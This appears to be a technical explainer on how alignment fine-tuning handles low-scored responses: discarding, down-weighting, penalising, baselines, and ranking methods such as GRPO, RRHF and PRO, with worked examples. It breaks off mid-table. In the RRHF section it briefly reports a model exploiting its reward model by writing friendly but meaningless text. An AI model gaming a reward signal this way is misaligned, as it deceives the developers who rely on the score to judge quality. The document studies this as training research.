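# Low-scored model responses in alignment fine-tuning: discarding, down-weighting or penalising them

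## Three ways to use a badly scored response

Alignment fine-tuning adjusts a language model that already predicts text well so that its responses become more helpful, more accurate or safer. In a common method, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and an optimiser changes the model's parameters based on the ratings. Training should make the well-scored responses more likely. Developers can discard the badly scored ones, keep them at a smaller weight than the good ones, or train the model to produce them less often.

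The three options use nearly the same calculation and differ only in the weight they give a badly scored response. Discarding sets the weight to zero, down-weighting sets it slightly above zero, and penalising sets it below zero.

### Sampling, scoring and updating

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a loop in which the policy generates responses to prompts from a training set, a scorer rates each response, and an optimiser updates the policy. The loop then repeats with new responses, often for thousands of batches or more.

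For open-ended tasks such as chat, the score, or reward, comes from a reward model. This is a second language model that developers fine-tune on human comparisons between pairs of texts, so that it outputs one number for how good a response is. For mathematics and code, developers can often use a verifier, a program that checks the response against a known answer or a test. A verifier typically gives 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, though some researchers use +1 and −1.

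Both kinds of score contain mistakes. The introduction to Lambert's RLHF Book describes the reward signal as at best a proxy for what developers want. In *RAFT* (2023), Dong, Xiong and colleagues trained a reward model on a public set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and it picked the human-preferred response in 75.48% of validation pairs. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reports that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a set of human judgements on individual steps of mathematical solutions. Some badly scored responses are therefore good ones. Discarding them wastes useful training data, while penalising them teaches the model to avoid good responses.

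The simplest treatment of the scores is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, also called RAFT or RFT. The developer samples several responses, keeps the well-scored ones and trains the model on them as if they were human-written demonstrations. Dong and colleagues sample K responses to each prompt, add the highest-scoring one to the training set and discard the other K − 1. The fine-tuned model then generates the next round of responses. Only the ranking of the rewards matters, so multiplying every reward by ten would not change which responses are kept.

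Whether a response counts as badly scored can depend on which responses it is compared with. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses to each. Keeping the best response to each prompt retains one with a reward of 0.6, the highest for the fifth prompt, and drops one with a reward of 0.7, because another response to the third prompt scored 0.9. Keeping the five best responses overall retains the 0.7 response but leaves the fifth prompt out of training. Selecting per prompt therefore covers every prompt but includes some mediocre responses, while selecting overall sets a higher standard but trains mostly on prompts the model already handles well.

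Which model wrote the responses also matters. A response is on-policy if it comes from the current version of the policy, and off-policy if it comes from an earlier version or from another model. A fixed dataset of responses is off-policy from the start or soon becomes so. Lambert describes two ways that training drifts off-policy even when the system keeps sampling new responses. First, developers often take between one and four optimisation steps on each batch, and after the first step the model differs slightly from the one that wrote it. Second, large systems sample and train on separate machines, and the sampling machines may be running slightly older parameters.

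The usual correction for responses sampled from an older model is to multiply each response's weight by the importance ratio, which is the response's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. The ratio is 1 when the two models are the same and moves away from 1 as they diverge.

*DeepSeekMath* tested the value of fresh samples by comparing two forms of rejection-sampling fine-tuning on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. One drew responses from the frozen starting model and the other from the current policy. The two did about equally well early in training, when the current policy was still nearly identical to the starting model, but the version with fresh samples did clearly better later.

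### One update with a weight of either sign

Most of these methods share one formula for the update. For a prompt x and sampled responses y₁, y₂ and so on,

change in parameters ∝ Σᵢ wᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Here π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the policy gives to response yᵢ. The gradient, ∇ log π(yᵢ | x), is the direction to move the parameters to make that response more likely. The weight wᵢ sets how far to move and whether to move along the gradient or against it. *DeepSeekMath* calls this weight the gradient coefficient and derives it for several methods, and the table gives the main ones. DPO in the table is Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and dispreferred responses and measures both against a fixed reference model.

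| Method | Source of responses | Weight if well scored | Weight if badly scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Examples chosen by people | 1 | None in the data |
| Rejection sampling, offline | The starting model | 1 | 0 |
| Rejection sampling, online | The current policy | 1 | 0 |
| DPO | The starting model, in pairs | Between 0 and 1 | The same number, negative |
| GRPO | The current policy | Positive | Negative |

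A weight of zero discards the response, so it has no effect on training. A negative weight reverses the gradient and makes the response less likely. DPO gives the two responses in a pair opposite weights, which shrink in size as the policy separates the pair in the right order. The preferred response can still lose probability during training, an effect called likelihood displacement.

A small positive weight still trains the model to imitate a bad response, though people more easily misread this option as mild disapproval. If good responses get a weight of 1 and a bad one gets 0.2, the gradient still points towards the bad response, and the model takes a smaller step in that direction. This holds for all reward-weighted regression, the family of methods in which the weight grows with the reward but never falls below zero.

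### What a weight does to the next token

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_v = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

where z_v is the logit of token v. The log-probability of a whole response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a weight on the response acts on every token in it. Suppose the response contains token y at some position. Taking the logarithm gives

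log p_y = z_y − log Σ_u exp(z_u)

The first term changes only with the logit of y itself. The derivative of the second term with respect to z_v is p_v. Multiplying by the weight w gives the change in the logit of any token v:

change in z_v ∝ w · (1 if v is y, otherwise 0, minus p_v)

A positive weight raises the logit of y in proportion to 1 − p_y and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's current probability. A negative weight does the reverse, lowering the logit of y and raising the others, with the largest increase going to the most likely of the other tokens.

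Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and a badly scored response contained C. A weight of −1 with a step size of 1 lowers the logit of C by 0.85 and raises those of A, B and D by 0.50, 0.30 and 0.05. The table compares the resulting probabilities with those from some other updates that start from the same probabilities.

| Update | A | B | C | D |
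|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, or weight 0 on C | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Weight +0.2 on C | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Weight −1 on C | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Weight +1 on A | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The penalty lowers C's probability by about 0.10, and nearly all of that goes to A, which was already the most likely token. The softmax divides by a total that has grown by a factor of 1.35, so a token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than ln 1.35, about 0.30. A's logit rises by much more than that. B's rises by only slightly more, so its probability barely changes. D's logit also rises, but by less than 0.30, so D loses a little probability.

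A second identical penalty moves the probabilities to roughly 0.71, 0.25, 0.01 and 0.03, with B now falling too. Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. Penalising one option also takes probability from most of the others and shifts it to the most likely one. If A is the right answer, the penalty improves the model without training it on a correct response, but if A is another mistake, the penalty makes that mistake more common.

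The positive update on A raises A to a similar probability, but mostly by taking from B, which drops from 0.30 to 0.18, while C keeps 0.11. Rewarding the most likely token therefore lowers the second most likely token the most, whether or not that token is any good, and leaves much of the bad token's probability in place. Penalising C removes C without lowering B, at least on the first step.

A positive push on A is proportional to 1 − p_A, so it fades to nothing as A approaches certainty. A negative push on C is proportional to 1 − p_C, so it grows towards its maximum as C becomes rare, and the loss has no lower limit. This is mainly a problem for old negatives that the model has stopped producing, because with on-policy sampling a model that rarely writes C will rarely supply an example of C to penalise. The derivation above differentiates the logarithm of the probability. *The Surprising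 Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) instead differentiates the probability itself, which multiplies every entry by p_y. The directions stay the same, but the push on a very rare token dies away.

Zhu and colleagues give a more favourable account of penalties than the squeezing effect suggests. They emphasise that the other logits rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so that the model falls back on alternatives that already had high probability. This is correct for the logits, but in the four-token example the plausible runner-up gains almost no probability and the unlikely token loses some.

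This analysis assumes that training can move each logit independently. In a real model, the same parameters produce the logits at every position and for every prompt, so an update aimed at one token also changes the logits of others elsewhere. The simplification still seems to capture some real behaviour. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) models the rejected response in DPO as a training step with a negative learning rate in a plain softmax classifier. The squeezing effect appears in that classifier, and several of its other behaviours also appear when researchers fine-tune real language models.

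The harm from down-weighting is easier to see over a whole training run than in a single row of the table. Suppose the training data for this position consist of one good response with token A at weight 1 and one bad response with token C at weight 0.2. The two logit changes balance when each token's probability equals its share of the total weight, which is 5/6 for A and 1/6 for C. The model therefore goes from choosing the bad token 15% of the time to almost 17%, even though the bad response had only a fifth of the good one's weight.

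### How a baseline turns a low reward into a penalty

Many reward models and verifiers never output a negative number, but methods that use them still penalise responses. These methods subtract a reference value, called the baseline, from every reward. The result is called the advantage, and it gives a response a negative weight when its reward is below the baseline. A common baseline is the average reward of the responses to the same prompt.

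The first prompt in Lambert's example has four responses with rewards of 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. If the rewards serve as weights, the model imitates all four responses, including the worst, which gets a weight of 0.2. Subtracting the average reward of 0.425 gives advantages of 0.275, −0.125, 0.075 and −0.225. If these serve as weights instead, the second and fourth responses become negative examples.

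Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) turns this into a full training method. For each prompt, the policy samples a group of responses, 64 of them in *DeepSeekMath*. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and uses the result as the weight for every token in that response. In the example above, the standard deviation is about 0.19 and the weights become 1.43, −0.65, 0.39 and −1.17. GRPO also multiplies by the importance ratio and clips it, so the current batch stops lowering the probability of a token in a penalised response once that probability has fallen by more than a set margin. Another term in the loss discourages the policy from moving far from a reference model.

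Before GRPO, the standard method was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which computes its baseline with a second network, about the size of the policy, trained to predict future reward. Using the group mean instead saves the memory and computation that this network needs. It may also lose little accuracy, since *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, as samples accumulate, GRPO behaves like an idealised method that knows the policy's true expected reward at every stage.

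The change of sign is easiest to see with verifier scores. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), uses GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A zero used directly as a weight would discard the wrong answer, as rejection sampling does. Under GRPO, if two answers in a group of eight are correct, the mean reward is 0.25, and each correct answer gets a weight of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If six are correct, each correct answer gets about 0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect through its rewards, so in practice GRPO discards the failures on any problem that the model cannot yet solve at all.

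It might seem that subtracting a baseline must change what the model learns. With on-policy data, on average, it does not. Return to a single position and let r_v be the reward for choosing token v. The policy samples each token as often as its probability dictates, so the expected change in the logit of v works out as

p_v · (r_v − average reward)

whether or not the method subtracts a baseline first. Even with rewards that are all positive, a below-average token loses ground over many samples, because the better tokens appear too and push it down. What the baseline changes is the noise. Without one, each bad sample raises its own probability, and training relies on later samples to undo the damage. With one, the bad sample lowers its own probability at once. Lambert notes that the noise is worst when rewards are sparse, with most samples scoring exactly 0 or 1.

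The equivalence fails for off-policy data. If an older model chose token v with probability q_v and the current model chooses it with probability p_v, subtracting a baseline b adds −b · (q_v − p_v) to the expected change in the logit of v. This term is zero only when the two models agree or when the importance ratio corrects for the difference. Otherwise, a positive baseline pushes the policy away from tokens the older model favoured more than the current one does, including good ones.

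## Filtering, weighting and labelling responses from the same scored data

Subtracting a baseline turns a low reward into a penalty only if the method uses the result directly as the weight. Reward-weighted regression usually passes the reward through an exponential first:

w = exp(R / β)

Here R is the reward and β is a positive constant, the temperature. An exponential is always positive, so no response becomes a negative example. Subtracting the dataset's average reward beforehand multiplies every weight by the same factor and leaves their proportions unchanged. (A later method, RIFT, uses the signed reward itself as the weight, which does produce negative examples.)

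Score-conditioned training also keeps bad responses. It trains on every response at full weight but includes the score in the input. The model learns what good and bad responses look like, and at inference time the developer puts a high score in the input. Two groups compared this method with filtering and weighting in 2023. Both found almost no benefit from weighting, but their settings made the weights so nearly equal that neither result is much evidence about weighting in general.

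### Hu and colleagues' comparison on chat data

Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, began with an 8-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on instructions. They drew about 100,000 samples from the datasets behind that model and behind their reward model, scored them with the reward model, and rescaled the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then trained with three losses, for a prompt x and a response y:

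| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| Filtering | −log π(y \| x) if R > 0, otherwise 0 |
| Reward-weighted regression | −exp(R / 5) · log π(y \| x) |
| Score-conditioned training | −log π(y \| x, R) |

The baselines were the instruction-tuned model without further training and a PPO model that generated its own responses to the same prompts. Hu and colleagues ranked the answers to 160 test prompts by hand, judging richness, clarity and friendliness but not truthfulness. They also used GPT-4 to score each answer from 1 to 10.

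| Method | Human ranking | GPT-4, Vicuna prompts | GPT-4, MT-Bench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-conditioned | Joint first | 7.65 | 6.47 | 65 |
| PPO | Joint first | 7.42 | 6.62 | 730 |
| Filtering | Third | 6.33 | 5.78 | 27.5 |
| Supervised baseline | Fourth | 6.62 | 6.29 | Not given |
| Reward-weighted | Fifth | 5.93 | 5.31 | 64 |

Filtering ranked above the supervised baseline in the human evaluation but below it on GPT-4's average scores. When Hu and colleagues converted GPT-4's scores into a ranking for each prompt, however, filtering again ranked above the baseline. This can happen if filtering beat the baseline by a small margin on many prompts and lost by a large margin on fewer. With only 160 prompts, it remains unclear whether filtering helped.

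The score-conditioned model learned the bad responses along with the good ones. When asked for time-management advice with a requested score of 5, it gave a numbered list of suggestions, but with a score of −5 it produced an unrelated request for Python code. Labelling therefore keeps the bad behaviour in the model and relies on the label to suppress it, which is a weakness if users can change the label.

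### How the temperature controls the weighting

Most of the rescaled rewards lay between −2.5 and 2.5. At a temperature of 5, the weights for that range run only from about 0.61 to 1.65, so the best responses count less than three times as much as the worst.

The table below shows the inferred effects of other temperatures, which Hu and colleagues did not measure. It assumes that the rewards follow a normal distribution, in which case weighting by exp(R / β) raises the average reward of the training data by 1/β.

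| Treatment | Weight at R = −2.5 | Weight at R = 2.5 | Share of weight on below-average responses | Average reward of weighted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| β = 5 | 0.61 | 1.65 | 42% | 0.2 |
| β = 1 | 0.08 | 12.2 | 16% | 1.0 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.007 | 148 | 2% | 2.0 |
| Filtering at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 |

At the chosen temperature, below-average responses still carried 42% of the total weight, compared with 50% without weighting. Lowering the temperature β moves weight towards the highest-scored responses. As β approaches zero, nearly all of the weight goes to a few responses, which amounts to filtering with a very high threshold. This wastes data, since at β = 0.5 the weighted dataset has an effective size of only about 2% of the original. A temperature of about 1.25 would have matched the filter's average reward of 0.8 with an effective size of half the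 original, roughly the share the filter keeps.

Nearly equal weights can explain why weighting did no better than ordinary training, but not why it did worse than the supervised baseline. A plausible reason is that the 100,000 samples included responses from the reward model's comparison pairs, which the supervised baseline had not trained on. People had rejected one response in each pair, and the reward-weighted model probably imitated many of these rejected responses at more than half weight. Training on the same samples with equal weights would have tested this explanation, but Hu and colleagues report no such run.

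One of their sample answers fits this account. Asked whether job creation or technological progress matters more, the reward-weighted model replied only "Technological progress". The score-conditioned model, which was trained on the same responses with their scores attached, wrote a full paragraph.

### Toxic text, personal data and code style

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) ran a broader comparison on much smaller models, with 124 million parameters. They trained each model from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens of general text or Python code. Automatic tools scored every sentence for toxicity or personal data, or every line of code for breaches of Python's style guide.

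Filtering dropped documents with a low average score and repeated the remaining ones to fill the same token budget. Score-conditioned training put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line. Korbak and colleagues also tested advantage-weighted regression, which subtracts a learned prediction of the reward from the reward and uses the exponential of the result as a weight. The prediction varies from token to token, so it changes the relative sizes of the weights, but every weight stays positive.

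Unlikelihood training was the only method that penalised bad text. For each token in a badly scored segment, it maximises log(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. The gradient on that token's logit is proportional to p, so it shrinks as the token becomes less likely, unlike the gradient from an ordinary negative weight.

Score-conditioned training gave the best overall results. It cut the average toxicity score of the model's samples from 0.0141 under ordinary training to 0.0011. Filtering worked best on code style and was also competitive on toxicity and personal data. However, on personal data and code style it moved the model furthest from GPT-3, and Korbak and colleagues used that distance as a rough measure of lost capability. Unlikelihood training reduced toxicity substantially, but it reduced the personal data and code style problems only slightly. Under adversarial prompting,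 it was the most robust method on toxicity and the least robust on personal data.

Both weighted methods improved the scores only a little and reduced capability significantly. The most extreme case was the model trained with reward-weighted regression on toxicity. After further training on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, it averaged 58.2, compared with 72.1 for the ordinarily trained model and 53.4 for one that started from random parameters.

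The published settings suggest that weighting contributed little to this. The toxicity reward ranged from −1 to 0 and the temperature was 1, so the weights ranged from 0.37 to 1, and most text had a weight near 1. But the batch size was 1,024 for reward-weighted regression and 64 for ordinary training. With the same number of tokens, the reward-weighted model received one-sixteenth as many updates, so it may have been undertrained.

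In Korbak and colleagues' experiments on personal data and code style, reward-weighted regression was almost identical to ordinary training because it gave nearly the same weight to all text. The reward was minus the number of violations per character, and the temperature was 10, so even text with a violation every ten characters would get a weight of exp(−0.01), or about 0.99. They chose this temperature for both tasks as the best of those they tried, so stronger weighting may have done worse.

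They also applied the same objectives as fine-tuning, which is closer to alignment practice. They trained models ordinarily for 50% or 90% of the token budget, then used one of the five objectives for the rest. Score-conditioned training again worked well, but it was much less effective when started late. On personal data, using it from the beginning lowered the score to 0.0013, while the best fine-tuning reached 0.0018 with about 1.6 billion tokens and 0.0023 with about 300 million. Even the shorter run used 10% of the training budget, far more than fine-tuning normally gets.

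### The effect of using other authors' text

Both datasets included text from sources other than the model in training. Hu and colleagues used responses from people and other models, including GPT-3.5, and Korbak and colleagues used existing documents and code. The experiments therefore show how to learn from a mixed collection of text written by others, and give only indirect evidence about how to treat a model's own failures.

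Each method's effect depends on whether the responses come from the model being trained or from other sources. A low-scored response from another source may contain mistakes the model would never make, so discarding it loses little and penalising it helps little. Filtering responses from other sources can also teach the model better answers than it could have written, whereas filtering its own samples can only select among answers it already produces. Labels may reflect differences between sources as well as differences in quality. If one source gives mostly short answers and another mostly long ones, the model may learn to associate a high score with the second source's style.

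In Hu and colleagues' experiment, PPO generated new responses during training and could push the model away from below-average ones, while the other three methods did neither. PPO's advantage over filtering could therefore come from the new responses, the penalties or both. None of the other three methods directly compares two responses to the same prompt, as a ranking term does.

### Importance-weighted fine-tuning

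Research since 2025 has mostly moved from the reward to the model's own probabilities as the source of the weights. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, start from the observation that fine-tuning on filtered data already maximises a lower bound on the expected reward. Let π_ref be the model that wrote the data and ρ the importance ratio, π / π_ref. The expected reward of the current model equals the average of ρ · R over that data. For any positive ρ,

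ρ ≥ 1 + log ρ

so, as long as R is never negative,

expected reward ≥ average of R · log π(y | x) + constant

If R is 1 for responses that pass the filter and 0 for the rest, the right-hand side is the objective of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. With graded rewards, it becomes a form of reward-weighted regression. The argument does not cover penalties, because a negative R reverses the inequality. The two sides are equal only when ρ is 1, so the bound loosens as the model moves away from the one that generated the data.

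Qin and Springenberg illustrate the loss with a choice between two levers. The right lever always gives a reward of 1, and the left one gives it half the time. If the data come from random choices, the successes contain twice as many right pulls as left pulls. A model fine-tuned on these successes picks the right lever two-thirds of the time and gets an average reward of 5/6, although always pulling right would give 1.

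Their remedy, importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning, multiplies each surviving example by q / π_ref, where q is a slightly older copy of the current model. If each copy trains until it matches its weighted data, the weights after the first round are 4/3 for right pulls and 2/3 for left pulls. This changes the ratio of right to left pulls in the data from 2:1 to 4:1, and the next round changes it to 8:1. The model's share of right pulls rises from 67% to 80% to 89% and approaches 100%. Drawing new samples from the current model and filtering them would also double the odds each round, so on this problem importance weighting has the same effect as online rejection sampling without new samples.

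Qin and Springenberg describe this as recovering information from discarded failures. The failures never enter the loss. The information comes from knowing that the original choices were evenly split, so the method needs a good estimate of π_ref.

The same compounding can amplify chance differences. Suppose both levers are equally good but the left one happens to supply 55% of the successes. Ten rounds on the same data would raise its share to about 88%. With new samples in each round, the errors would partly cancel. Qin and Springenberg limit the weights to keep the model from collapsing onto one option. In *GIFT*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that even ordinary supervised fine-tuning narrows the model's distribution enough to hamper later reinforcement learning.

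For their language-model test, Qin and Springenberg fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 curated reasoning traces and compared it with published results for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data:

| Benchmark | Ordinary fine-tuning | Importance-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 56.7% | 66.7% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 60.6% | 64.1% |

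AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the ten-point gain is three more correct answers. Another model wrote the traces, and Qin and Springenberg could not compute its probabilities, so they used their own starting model as π_ref. The weight measured how much more likely a trace had become since training began, which is not a true importance ratio. Every trace had also passed the curators' selection, so the test compared ways of weighting good examples and included no low-scored responses.

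Their robot-control experiments address that question more directly because the data had graded scores. They kept the top 10% of trajectories, counting those above the 95th percentile twice and those above the 98th three times. On mixed-quality data for a simulated walking robot, filtering alone scored 58.8, filtering with these extra counts scored 66.2, and adding importance weights raised the score to 75.8. On data from expert controllers, the three methods scored nearly the same. Weighting the kept trajectories by score seems to help when they still differ in quality, but this has not been shown for chat responses.

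*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) independently tested importance-weighted fine-tuning and found a smaller benefit and a large side effect. The weighted model's AIME 2024 score rose from 11.25 to 17.64, compared with 19.38 for the paper's own method, but its score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, fell from 73.94 to 43.92. Ordinary fine-tuning can also erode instruction following, so the weights may not be the only cause. The test also applied a separate ratio to each token, whereas Qin and Springenberg's main version uses one weight for the whole response. Their own token-level variant scored lower on two of the three benchmarks, with 63.3% on AIME and 60.6% on GPQA.

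Dynamic Fine-Tuning, the method in *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), needs neither a reward nor a reference model. It multiplies each token's log-likelihood loss by the token's current probability to offset an implicit weighting in supervised fine-tuning. *GFT* (2026) shows this weighting by writing supervised fine-tuning as reinforcement learning on the model's own samples. A sample gets a reward only if it matches the demonstration, and importance sampling divides that reward by the model's probability of producing the sample. Demonstrations the model is unlikely to produce therefore get very large weights. Multiplying by the probability offsets this token by token, so the model learns little from tokens to which it assigns low probability.

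Dynamic Fine-Tuning gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. This can work against the purpose of training, because an unlikely token may be a labelling error or may be what the model needs to learn. On AIME 2024, the method scored 10.73 in the same independent test, slightly below the untrained model's 11.25. Zhu, Su and colleagues analyse it as a form of reward-weighted regression in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), and find that it tightens the bound on expected reward but is unstable on some tasks. Their version ties the weighting distribution to the base model to keep training stable.

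## Adding a ranking term to likelihood training

A ranking term compares responses to the same prompt and trains the model to give the better-scored one a higher probability, whereas filtering and reward weighting treat each response separately. A developer can then train on the best response as usual and use the others as negative examples, without computing a baseline. Two methods from 2023, RRHF and PRO, added such a term to ordinary fine-tuning.

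### RRHF

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, start with several responses to each prompt, which can come from the model itself, other models or people. A reward model scores them. The policy then gives each response a score of its own, the average log-probability of its tokens:

sᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x) / length of yᵢ

Without the division, long responses would rank low simply because they contain more tokens. For every pair in which response i has a lower reward than response j, the ranking term adds a hinge penalty:

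max(0, sᵢ − sⱼ)

The penalty is zero if the policy already gives the better response a higher probability. Otherwise it pushes sⱼ up and sᵢ down with a fixed strength, however small the error. RRHF adds a likelihood term, −log π(y | x), for the highest-scoring response only. The total loss is the unweighted sum of the two terms.

The table applies the ranking term to four responses with the rewards from Lambert's first prompt and some invented policy scores.

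| Response | Reward | Policy score s | Pairs pushing it up | Pairs pushing it down | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | −1.2 | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| B | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.3 | −1.4 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| D | 0.2 | −0.9 | 0 | 3 | −3 |

D is the worst response and the most probable, so all three of its pairs push its probability down. C has a below-average reward, so GRPO would give it a negative weight, but the ranking term raises its probability because D is worse and more probable. A ranking term therefore penalises a low-reward response only if it is more probable than a better one.

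Yuan and colleagues tested RRHF on Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, using prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH-RLHF). In the main setting, each prompt had four responses from the model and two from the dataset, one that people had preferred and one they had rejected. RRHF raised the average reward from −1.18 to −1.03, the same as PPO. Human judges also rated the two about equal, with 27 wins for RRHF, 25 losses and 48 ties.

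Removing the ranking term lowered the reward from −1.03 to −1.14. Training on the best response alone therefore gave only about a quarter of the improvement. Three repeats of RRHF in a similar setting ranged from −1.01 to −1.05, so the difference is probably larger than the noise between runs. In preliminary experiments, however, multiplying the ranking term by 10 or 100 made the results worse.

The choice of responses mattered at least as much as the loss. When Yuan and colleagues trained on only the two dataset responses, three different starting models all ended at −1.31, which for Alpaca was worse than no training. The best responses in that data averaged −1.28, and in most other settings the trained model also ended close to the average of the best responses in its data. Yuan and colleagues conclude that RRHF learns to imitate the best of the n responses it sees. The ranking term helps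 the model match those responses but does little to help it surpass them.

Sampling new responses from the current policy every 32 steps removed this ceiling and raised the reward to 0.34, but the model exploited the reward model by writing friendly, meaningless text. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model made the text more normal and brought the reward to −0.86, still better than PPO.

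### PRO

*Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PRO, which uses the same length-normalised scores as RRHF but compares each response with all the worse ones at once instead of splitting the ranking into pairs. PRO first contrasts the best response with the rest, then drops it and contrasts the second best with those that remain, and so on.

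For n responses sorted from best to worst, let g(k, i) be the reward of response k minus the reward of response i, and let G(k) be the largest of these gaps for response k. The ranking loss is

L = −Σₖ log [ exp(G(k) · sₖ) / (exp(G(k) · sₖ) + Σᵢ exp(g(k, i) · sᵢ)) ]

where k runs from 1 to n − 1 and i runs over the responses worse than k. Song and colleagues write the gaps as temperatures, each equal to one divided by a gap. The purpose is to penalise a much worse response heavily and a slightly worse one lightly.

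PRO adds a likelihood term on the best response, weighted by 0.05 · (n − 1)², where n is the number of responses. The weight therefore grows with the length of the list, from 0.05 for two responses to 0.2 for three and 0.8 for five.

Song and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on HH-RLHF, first with the original pairs and then with a third response added from Alpaca or ChatGPT. A reward model not used in training scored the results from 0 to 100.

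| Method | Original pairs | Third response from Alpaca | Third response from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood on the best response | 48.83 | 57.66 | 63.83 |
| RLHF | 48.93 | 57.28 | 58.65 |
| RRHF | 52.25 | 55.39 | 63.12 |
| DPO | 52.75 | 59.27 | 64.10 |
| PRO | 55.35 | 58.72 | 67.97 |

PRO scored highest on two of the three datasets and slightly below DPO on the third. With three responses, RRHF scored lower on both datasets than imitating the best response and discarding the rest, contrary to what Yuan and colleagues found in their own ablation. The ranking term helped RRHF most on the original pairs, where the best available response was often mediocre.

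PRO's advantage is less clear in direct judgements. The version trained on pairs won 22.5% of human comparisons against the original dataset's preferred responses, lost 21.25% and tied the rest. GPT-4 judged it the winner in 55% and the loser in about 41%.

Adding poor responses sometimes helped more than adding better ones. With four responses per prompt, adding one from Curie, an older and weaker model, and one from Alpaca gave better results than adding two from Alpaca. Song and colleagues suggest that varied negative examples expose the model to more kinds of behaviour to avoid.

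### Why PRO needs either the gaps or the likelihood term

Song and colleagues also tested PRO with parts removed. Each cell below gives the reward score, then BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. A very low BLEU score can indicate that the text is incoherent.

| Version | Original pairs | Third response from Alpaca | Third response from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PRO | 55.35 / 21.54 | 58.72 / 22.11 | 67.97 / 23.07 |
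| No gap scaling | 55.04 / 21.41 | 58.40 / 21.34 | 68.40 / 22.98 |
| No likelihood term | 53.25 / 9.85 | 59.71 / 18.29 | 67.84 / 21.84 |
| Neither | 46.17 / 5.14 | 32.33 / 2.05 | 43.16 / 6.25 |

Gap scaling makes almost no difference while the likelihood term is present, and on the ChatGPT data the version without gap scaling scored slightly higher. Removing both gap scaling and the likelihood term causes a collapse. Song and colleagues argue that gap scaling prevents excessive penalties when responses have nearly equal scores, and that the likelihood term has a similar effect because it gives more weight to the best response.

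The formula suggests a more specific reason, which is that gap scaling implicitly adds a likelihood term when there are three or more responses. Suppose three responses have rewards of 3, 2.9 and 1, and all have a policy score of −1. Without gap scaling, the first contrast pushes the best response up by 0.67 and each of the others down by 0.33, so the pushes cancel. With gap scaling, it pushes the best response up by 1.77 and the others down by only 0.08 and 0.23. The upward push is larger because PRO multiplies the best response's score by the largest gap and each other score by its own gap.

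With two responses there is only one gap, so the pushes cancel again. This matches the ablation, where removing the explicit likelihood term cut BLEU by more than half on the original pairs but by much less on the three-response data. The extra response alone cannot explain the difference, because the version with neither component also had three responses and still collapsed.

A pure ranking loss depends only on the differences between scores. It can be just as low when both responses become less probable, as long as the worse one falls further. A likelihood term, explicit or implicit, keeps at least one good response probable.

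### How likelihood weights and ranking pushes combine

RRHF and PRO apply the likelihood term only to the best response. A developer who already uses reward-weighted regression might instead keep the weights on all responses and add a ranking term to correct their order. The likelihood term would then raise the probability of a low-scored response while the ranking term lowered it.

Suppose the bad response has a likelihood weight of 0.4 and a hinge ranking term pushes it down with a strength of 1. While the bad response is more probable than the good one under the policy, its net weight is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, and training makes it less likely. Once the good response is more probable, the hinge term drops to zero and the bad response's net weight becomes +0.4. The likelihood term then trains the model to imitate the bad response, making it more likely again.

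In a small model of this training, the policy chooses between only these two responses, the good one has a likelihood weight of 1, and their log-probabilities serve as the ranking scores. With the likelihood term alone, the bad response's probability settles at its share of the total weight, 0.4/1.4, or about 29%. The next table gives the results for several losses.

| Loss | Net weight on the bad response in the wrong order | Net weight in the right order | Final probability of the bad response |
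|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of 1 and 0.4, no ranking | +0.4 | +0.4 | 29% |
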